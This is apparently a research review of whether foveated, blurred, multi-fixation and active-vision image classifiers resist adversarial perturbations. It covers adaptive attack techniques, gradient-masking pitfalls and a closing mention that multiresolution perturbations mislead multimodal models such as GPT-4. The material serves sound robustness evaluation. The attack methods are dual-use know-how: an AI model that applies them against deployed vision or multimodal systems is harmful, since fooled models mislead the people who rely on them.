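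Deza and Konkle trained networks to recognise 20 kinds of scene through this texture-like periphery, through variable blur or through uniform blur. They matched the three distortions to degrade the pictures by about the same amount on a standard measure of image similarity. The networks trained with blur came to depend on coarse detail, while those trained with the texture-like periphery stayed sensitive to fine detail and were about as accurate as networks trained on undistorted pictures. A texture-like periphery should therefore not protect a network in the way the filter argument proposes, by removing fine detail, though it could still disrupt the exact arrangement of a perturbation.

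In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of a Foveated Texture Transform Module*, Gant, Banburski and Deza (2021) tested this with adversarial attacks, which Deza and Konkle did not use. They added a texture module to a standard convolutional network, trained ten copies from different random starts on 20 kinds of scene and on 20 kinds of object, and attacked them with projected gradient descent. The module clearly improved robustness for scenes, but the improvement for objects was not statistically significant.

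This may be because texture is a good guide to many scenes, such as a forest path or the ocean, whereas recognizing objects depends more on how their parts are arranged. The belief that humans are immune to adversarial images is mostly about objects, for which the texture-like periphery showed no reliable benefit. The scores were also modest. Shah and Raj reported that the network's accuracy was 40% at ε ≈ 1.3, under an attack of only five steps.

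### Why attacks get through blur

An attacker can compute gradients through a blur as easily as through any other layer, as Elsayed and colleagues did with their retinal layer.

A picture with four pixels shows what the attacker gains. Suppose that a classifier's score is a weighted sum with weights 3, −2, 1 and −2. Without blur, an attacker can shift the score by ε × 8. Now add a blur that replaces pixels 1 and 2 with their average, and pixels 3 and 4 with theirs:

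| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights, no blur | 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 | ε × 8 |
| Original weights, seen through the blur | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | ε × 2 |
| New weights after training with the blur | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | ε × 8 |

The blur initially cuts the attack to a quarter of its strength. But a network trained with the blur can no longer use the difference between pixels 1 and 2, so it has to use the coarse difference between the left pair and the right pair, and its weights may grow to compensate. The attacker then raises both pixels on the left and lowers both on the right. The blur leaves this pattern unchanged, so the attack returns to full strength.

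The limit ε restricts how much each pixel may change but not how coarse the pattern of changes is. Blur therefore protects a network only if the weights it learns for coarse patterns are smaller in total than those it would have learned for fine ones. This is somewhat plausible, because pictures usually differ more in their coarse structure than in their fine detail, so a network may not need such large weights to tell them apart. It would explain why uniform blur helped in Shah and Raj's tests, but only a little.

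### Relying on coarse detail

A network could also become robust by learning to rely on coarse detail, even if it sees sharp images when attacked. Shah and Raj's hypothesis about human vision is of this kind, but their experiments cannot isolate it because R-Blur stays in place during testing and may also filter the perturbation. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing it directly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*.

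Shao and colleagues started with networks that a previous project had trained to match brain scans of people looking at photographs. These networks resist attacks better than ordinary ones, especially when the scans come from the later stages of the object-recognition pathway. To find out what kind of detail each network relied on, the researchers attacked it and measured how coarse or fine the successful perturbations were, reasoning that an attack of limited size concentrates on the detail to which the network is most sensitive. Across 11 networks, those that relied more on very coarse detail (below 3.5 cycles per picture) tended to be more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The correlation was 0.98 for a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per picture, which earlier research had found to be critical for human object recognition.

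This correlation could mean that relying on coarse detail makes networks robust, or that something else causes both. Shao and colleagues therefore trained new networks to prefer a chosen band of detail. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they scrambled the arrangement of all detail outside that band, so that only the detail inside it was useful. They then attacked the networks on sharp, unaltered pictures at ε from 1 to 7.

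Training networks to prefer the middle band made them less robust, and a stronger preference reduced robustness further. Training them to prefer coarse detail helped slightly or not at all, even though it changed what the networks relied on far more than matching them to brain scans had. Encouraging both preferences together also reduced robustness. Filtering some of the training pictures, for example by blurring them, gave no advantage.

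Reliance on coarse detail therefore looks more like a side effect of whatever makes the brain-matched networks robust than the cause of their robustness. This counts against the idea that blurred experience alone makes a visual system resistant to perturbations. The evidence is not conclusive, because the filtering was the same across the whole picture, whereas people see a sharp centre and a blurry surround at once. The networks were also small and trained on only 50 categories. Shao and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a fixed blurring layer did improve robustness, but they point out that such a layer also changes the gradients available to an attacker, which makes such gains hard to interpret.

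### Where adversarial training stands now

Adversarially trained networks have improved much since Shah and Raj's comparison. Bunzel reports that robust ImageNet classifiers now keep between 26% and 64% accuracy under a standard set of attacks at ε = 4. They classify between 50% and 84% of clean pictures correctly, which is 8.5 to 20 percentage points below ordinary networks of the same design. Only one of the 30 classifiers used extra training pictures.

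Size is not the main reason for their lead over R-Blur. A fairly small network with 28.6 million parameters, listed by Reznik and colleagues, correctly classifies 50.1% of images at ε = 4 and 73.4% of clean images. R-Blur's accuracy was only 2% at half that perturbation size.

Scores for adversarially trained networks can also be too high, although the corrections tend to be small. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists one such network that scored 44.78% under the standard attacks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories. An attack adapted to the network's design lowered its score to 42.25%.

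## Whether several fixations make neural networks robust

Fixating on several points in an image can make a neural network harder to fool, but the largest reported gains come from tests in which the attacker ignored the extra fixations. Shah and Raj's R-Blur gained ten percentage points from using five fixations instead of one, against an attacker with access to its gradients. Other models gained much more, but against weaker attackers. In the best-studied case, most of the gain disappeared once the attacker took into account how the network combined the views from different fixations.

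### A new crop after the attack

Luo and colleagues made an early case for several fixations in 2015. They used "foveation" to mean cropping a region of the picture, enlarging it to the network's usual input size and running the network on the result, without blurring anything.

Their argument starts from the local-linearity hypothesis. Many units in these networks output zero if their input is negative and pass it on unchanged if it is positive. Where the picture shows an object that the network recognises, many units are active, so a small change passes through them in proportion to its size. Near such a picture, the network therefore behaves like a weighted sum:

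score(x + δ) ≈ w·x + w·δ

Here x is the picture, δ is the perturbation, and w·x is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by its weight. This linear relationship holds only close to the picture. When Luo and colleagues gave the network the perturbation alone, the network's score was unrelated to the change in score that the perturbation caused when added to the picture.

Cropping and enlarging, written T, keeps the two parts separate:

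score(T(x + δ)) ≈ w·T(x) + w·T(δ)

The crop barely changes the object's contribution to the score, because the network was trained on objects at many positions and sizes. It was not trained to recognise a perturbation at different positions and sizes, so the perturbation's contribution should shrink. For example, if the object contributes 10 to the score and the perturbation contributes −12, the score is −2 and the answer is wrong. If the crop changes these contributions to 9.5 and −3, the score is 6.5 and the answer is right again.

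The results on ImageNet look spectacular. The table counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's top five.

| Network | Clean | Perturbed | Perturbed, cropped to the object | Perturbed, three crops at eye-catching places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78% | 0.5% | 78% | 71% |
| GoogLeNet | 87% | 1% | 83% | 79% |
| VGG | 85% | 0.6% | 83% | 82% |

The crops to the object relied on hand-drawn boxes. For the other crops, a separate model predicted which places would attract attention. Averaging over several crops added relatively little to the benefit of a single crop, so most of the improvement came from changing the view.

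These figures overstate the method's benefit, because the attack searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool the network on the whole picture. Such a perturbation barely moves the picture across the border between two categories, and almost any disturbance can move it back. When Luo and colleagues used perturbations of one fixed size for all pictures, cropping still produced a large gain in accuracy, 30 to 40 points, as long as the perturbations were invisible or nearly so.

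A more serious problem is that the defender chose the final crop after the attack was fixed. Luo and colleagues also computed perturbations for the cropped picture itself, which reduced accuracy to 2–3%, but shifting the crop slightly brought it back to 77–83%. The defender can always do this if the attacker has to commit to one crop first. Luo and colleagues count it as an advantage over adversarial training, since nobody can retrain a network after seeing the attack. But an attacker who knows which crops are possible can search for a perturbation that works on average across all of them, as Athalye and colleagues did for other changes of view in 2017. Luo and colleagues did not try this.

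People have the defender's advantage to some extent, because an attacker has to finish the picture before anyone looks at it. But the attacker can still plan for the likely fixations, because people look mostly at the object.

### Models that choose their own crops

*On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* tested two models that select which parts of an image to process. GFNet first shrinks the whole picture from 224 to 96 pixels across and makes an initial classification. A second network then picks a location, and GFNet crops a full-resolution 96-pixel square there. It does this three times and carries a summary from one look to the next. FALcon starts from a grid of preset points, expands a window around each promising one until it contains an object, and classifies the window with the highest confidence.

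The attacker in these tests knew neither the target model nor its gaze path. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* computed the perturbations at ε = 8 on ResNet34 and the larger ResNet50, ordinary networks that process the whole image at once, then tested GFNet and FALcon on the altered images.

| Network under test | Clean | Basic attack from ResNet34 | Stronger attack from ResNet34 | Stronger attack from ResNet50 |
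|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76% | 31% | 12% | 0% |
| FALcon | 73% | 50% | 29% | 12% |
| GFNet | 76% | 58% | 41% | 32% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 48% | 48% | 47% | 47% |

Both models were more accurate than the ordinary network under every attack, but not on clean images. The last column exaggerates the difference because it compares a white-box attack on ResNet50 with a transfer attack on the other models. The attacks barely reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy, though its robustness comes with lower accuracy on clean images.

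Much of GFNet's gain may come from shrinking the pictures rather than from fixations. The attacker designed the perturbations for pictures 224 pixels wide, and shrinking a picture to 96 pixels damages the perturbation too. To measure this, the researchers took pictures from the basic attack, which had reduced ResNet50's accuracy to 0%, shrank them and gave them back to ResNet50. Its accuracy rose to 46%. It scores only 52% on clean pictures of that size, so the attack now lowered its accuracy by only six points. GFNet scored 52% on the same attacked pictures, 24 points below its clean score. In a second comparison, at 128 pixels, the ordinary network scored 51% and GFNet scored 46%.

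When the researchers instead shrank the pictures before computing the perturbations, GFNet's accuracy fell from 52% to 18%, even though the attacker still knew nothing about GFNet's weights or gaze. Shrinking the pictures first may also remove detail that GFNet would normally use in its later looks.

Maps of FALcon's starting points show that a perturbation spoils some of them and leaves others intact, as the argument from eye movements requires. But when the researchers counted FALcon as correct if any of its final windows gave the right label, instead of only the most confident one, its accuracy under the basic attack from ResNet34 rose only from 50% to 54%. A perfect rule for choosing among these windows would therefore have added only four points, which suggests that different looks at an image mostly succeed or fail together.

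The 2025 journal version of *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* reports gains of 2% to 21%, again under transfer attacks. These attacks are still a relevant test for the question about people, who also mostly see perturbations computed on an ordinary network without accounting for gaze. The results show that such perturbations are less effective on a viewer that processes the picture differently, but shrinking the picture can be enough to weaken them.

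### Choosing patches inside a network

Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, built the Foveated Dynamic Transformer by adding modules to a standard self-attention network, which works on patches of the picture. At every stage of the network, one module selects which patches to process and passes the rest on unchanged. The "fixation budget" is the target share of patches to process. Another module gives each patch information about its surroundings at three scales.

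They tested the network on 100 ImageNet categories:

| Network | Clean | Average over 13 tests | Momentum attack, ε = 8 | Ordinary damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 80.9% | 26.3% | 0.9% | 56.0% |
| All patches selected | 84.5% | 32.5% | 2.5% | 62.9% |
| Half the patches | 81.9% | 33.3% | 3.1% | 57.8% |
| A fifth of the patches | 75.4% | 45.9% | 16.6% | 48.2% |

(The momentum attack resembles projected gradient descent, but each step also carries over some of the direction of earlier steps.)

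Average accuracy under attack rose by seven points at half the budget. It rose by more than six when the network selected every patch and so made no choice of where to look. On this measure, nearly all of the gain came from the extra information at different scales.

Akkaya and colleagues state that their model only takes inspiration from human vision. It has no blur that depends on eccentricity, it selects all its "fixations" in a single pass rather than one after another, and it cannot return to an earlier location. Even a strong result would therefore provide little evidence about saccades.

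The attacks were also fairly weak. One of the 13 tests was random noise, on which the half-budget network scored 77%. Of the 12 real attacks, three took a single step and only one took more than ten. An average over attacks is also a poor measure of robustness because an attacker needs only one that works, and the half-budget network scored 3.1% against the momentum attack.

The network that processes only a fifth of the patches did much better than the others under several attacks. It may be more robust because each stage uses less of the picture, but gradient masking could also explain the result. A yes-or-no choice about a patch gives an attacker no gradient to follow. Akkaya and colleagues trained the network with a smooth substitute for this choice but kept the hard choice when they computed the attacks. The network also had poor accuracy on images with ordinary damage, which gives no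 sign of a more general resistance.

### How to attack a moving gaze

A defence should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works and designs the attack around it. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, recommends this for every new defence. It is especially important for models with several fixations, because they can make gradients less useful to an attacker in several ways. The gradient may shrink over a long sequence of fixations, disappear at a discrete choice of where to look, or become noisy when the path is random. *REGroup* (2020) describes the same problems in other defences and checks for them with attacks that don't use gradients.

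Random fixations are the easiest to deal with. The gradient from one run describes only one path, and the model may take a different path next time. The attacker therefore runs the model many times and averages the gradients, looking for

the perturbation δ within ε that maximises: the average of L(x + δ, y) over the model's possible fixation paths

This attack is the one Athalye and colleagues used, with fixation paths in place of camera views. The attacker does not need to guess the exact path. If no single perturbation works well across the likely paths, the extra fixations provide real protection.

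A gaze that depends on the picture needs another technique. Suppose that a model rates the left side of a picture 0.52 and the right side 0.48, and looks at whichever is higher. A tiny change to a pixel leaves the choice as it was, so the gradient of the choice is zero. A slightly larger change could send the gaze to the right, where there may be nothing but background. To find that change, the attacker lets the model make its hard choice as usual but pretends, when computing the gradient, that it made a soft one. For example, the weight on the left side could be

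1 / (1 + e^(−(0.52 − 0.48) / 0.1))

which is about 60%, with the other 40% on the right. This weight changes smoothly with the ratings, so the gradient now points towards pixel changes that would move the gaze.

It also helps to test a model on a fixed fixation path that the attacker knows. This shows whether the model resists because its views from different fixations are hard to fool together, or only because the attacker can't predict where it will look. However, a fixed path prevents the attacker from misdirecting the gaze. The tests of R-Blur had this limitation, so they don't show whether its ten-point gain would survive an attack on the choice of fixations.

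Combining several looks can also lower accuracy. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) added random noise inside a network and compared a single run with the combined answer from 50 runs. Combining them raised accuracy by about eight points under weak attacks but lowered it under strong ones. To see why, suppose there are two possible answers and each of 15 independent looks is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right 79% of the time. If an attack reduces each look to 40%, the majority is right only 21% of the time, so a single look would be more accurate.

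### The dispute over "ensemble everything everywhere"

The measured robustness of the defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024 depends greatly on how carefully it is attacked. For CIFAR pictures, the defence makes copies at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, resizes them all to 32, and gives each its own noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and slight changes of contrast and colour. The network receives all four copies at once, not as a real sequence of fixations. Saccades, which bring an object into sharper or blurrier parts of the visual field, inspired the mix of resolutions, and microsaccades inspired the small shifts.

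The network then makes a prediction from each of many layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car often leaves the earlier layers' predictions at dog. They combined the layers with a rule called CrossMax. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each category's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that category's scores. Finally, it takes a middling score for each category, such as the third-highest, so that an excessively high score from one layer can't determine the answer.

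CrossMax is awkward to attack for the same reason as a hard choice of gaze. The result for a category depends mainly on one layer's score at a time. When the attacker raises that score, another layer's score may take its place, and the gradient the attacker was following no longer applies.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8, under a standard set of attacks and without any adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues trained the public version of the defence and got 62% and 48% with the same attacks. They then strengthened the attack step by step:

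| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 64% |
| Standard set of attacks | 62% | 48% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54% | 35% |
| Computed on a copy with a simple average in place of CrossMax | 33% | 22% |
| Gradients also averaged over the random changes | 28% | 20% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11% | 14% |

Replacing CrossMax made a large difference. The attack on the simplified copy worked better on the real defence than a direct attack did, which is a classic sign of gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues found another sign by retraining the end of the network so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found it only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to establish whether the defence was robust.

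Averaging over the random shifts and noise lowered accuracy by only a few more points at first. The last row combines several improvements, including more of this averaging, so the table doesn't show how much of the apparent robustness came from the random views and how much from CrossMax. The remaining 11% and 14% may be real resistance, but the best adversarially trained network keeps about 75% on CIFAR-10.

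In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues reported reducing the defence's accuracy almost to zero. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that their perturbations had exceeded the limit. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round allowed a change of 8 from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture. The perturbation had reached about 30 after four rounds and could reach 160 after all 20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from their corrected attack.

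Fort also gave a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, which uses all 54 layers. The 14% is for the public version, so the two figures are compatible, and both are far below the original 48%.

Fort's other objection, which is more relevant to human vision, is that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the defence, because they also change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience an attacked image of a house that the network classified as a "road", and one of a sea that it classified as a "mountain". Given a short list of possible answers, most of the audience agreed with the network, even though ε was only 8.

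This demonstration is intriguing, but it used only two pictures, both very coarse, and Fort doesn't report what the audience would have called the originals. It fits Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that, to people, some attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer match their original labels. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of the perturbations in their own successful attacks resembled the new category. They also point out that a network can be easy to fool even if perturbations against it often look meaningful.

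### Moving the camera

A camera that moves around an object gets more information from each new view than an eye that moves across a photograph. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this advantage to defend against adversarial patches. A patch, such as a pair of printed glasses on a face, covers a small part of the scene, and the attacker can change that part as much as they like. Patches are usually easy to see, unlike the faint perturbations in most research on human resistance.

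Their system starts with one view of a three-dimensional scene, makes a prediction and turns the camera. One network combines each new view with the information from earlier views, and another chooses the next movement. Training rewarded the system for every step that reduced its error. Its predecessor, *Embodied Active Defense* (2024), chose each movement for its immediate benefit and sometimes returned to earlier views. The newer system plans its movements over as many as 16 steps.

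In one test, a neural network had to judge whether two pictures showed the same person, with a patch covering 8% of the image. Without a defence, attackers could pass for someone else or avoid recognition every time. With the defence, they passed for someone else 7% of the time and avoided recognition 14% of the time in the worst case. Accuracy on clean faces stayed at 89%.

The attacks were much better suited to this defence than those on GFNet. Yang and colleagues designed patches to work across many possible camera movements. They also computed true gradients through the whole sequence of views and attacked the two networks separately. The worst-case figures include these attacks.

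When the camera moved at random and an ordinary face-recognition network combined the views, most kinds of patch failed, but one that the attacker had optimised to work from different angles still succeeded 77% of the time. A network that had learned to merge the views reduced this to 31%, learned movements reduced it to 11%, and the newer system reduced it to 7%. New views therefore help a great deal against most patches, but much less against those designed to work from several angles, unless the system also learns how to use the views.

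The system also had the advantage of training on scenes with adversarial patches, though not necessarily the kinds used in the tests. It did worse at classifying three-dimensional objects, where an attack that took the defence into account succeeded 29% of the time. That was still the best result among the defences compared; the next best was 45%.

Yang and colleagues limited the camera's angles so that it could not move to where the patch was out of sight. For objects, though, it could still turn up to 90° to the side, where a patch on the front would be hard to see. People can do the same by walking around a real object, but not with a photograph, because an eye movement reveals no hidden side and the perturbation stays on the same part of the picture. The results therefore support the value of exploring a scene, but they provide little evidence about saccades over a flat adversarial image.

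### Models that still need testing

FoAViS, which Hassler and colleagues introduced in 2026, comes much closer to human gaze than any of the models above. It makes four fixations on a picture, starting at the centre. At each fixation, it samples the picture along rings whose spacing grows with distance from the fixation point, so detail fades gradually towards the outside. It adds these samples to a map of the picture, which it uses to choose its next fixation. It learns where to fixate while it learns the task, and it tends to avoid places it has just visited.

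Hassler and colleagues compare 24 models with active gaze, including their own. Only four sample the picture in a way that closely follows biological vision, and of these only FoAViS also keeps a detailed spatial map. GFNet belongs to the larger group that cuts out plain rectangles.

No one appears to have published an adversarial attack on FoAViS. Such an attack would be a good test of the argument from eye movements, because the model's rings distort the same object differently depending on where it fixates. The gradients from different fixations may therefore have less in common than those from different crops, which would make it harder to fit one perturbation to all four fixations. However, the model chooses each fixation based on what it has already seen, so an attacker who misleads it at the first fixation might also misdirect the rest. A convincing attack would have to average over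 the model's possible sequences of fixations and use a smooth approximation of how it chooses them.

Multimodal models, which handle both pictures and text, raise a similar question because some can crop a picture and zoom in before they answer. Researchers have attacked such models in other ways, but no published attack appears to target their choice of where to zoom. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that perturbations built from several resolutions at once can mislead multimodal models, including GPT-4, even when the attacker computes them on other networks. These perturbations contain both coarse and fine patterns, so part of each would probably still work after the model zooms in.
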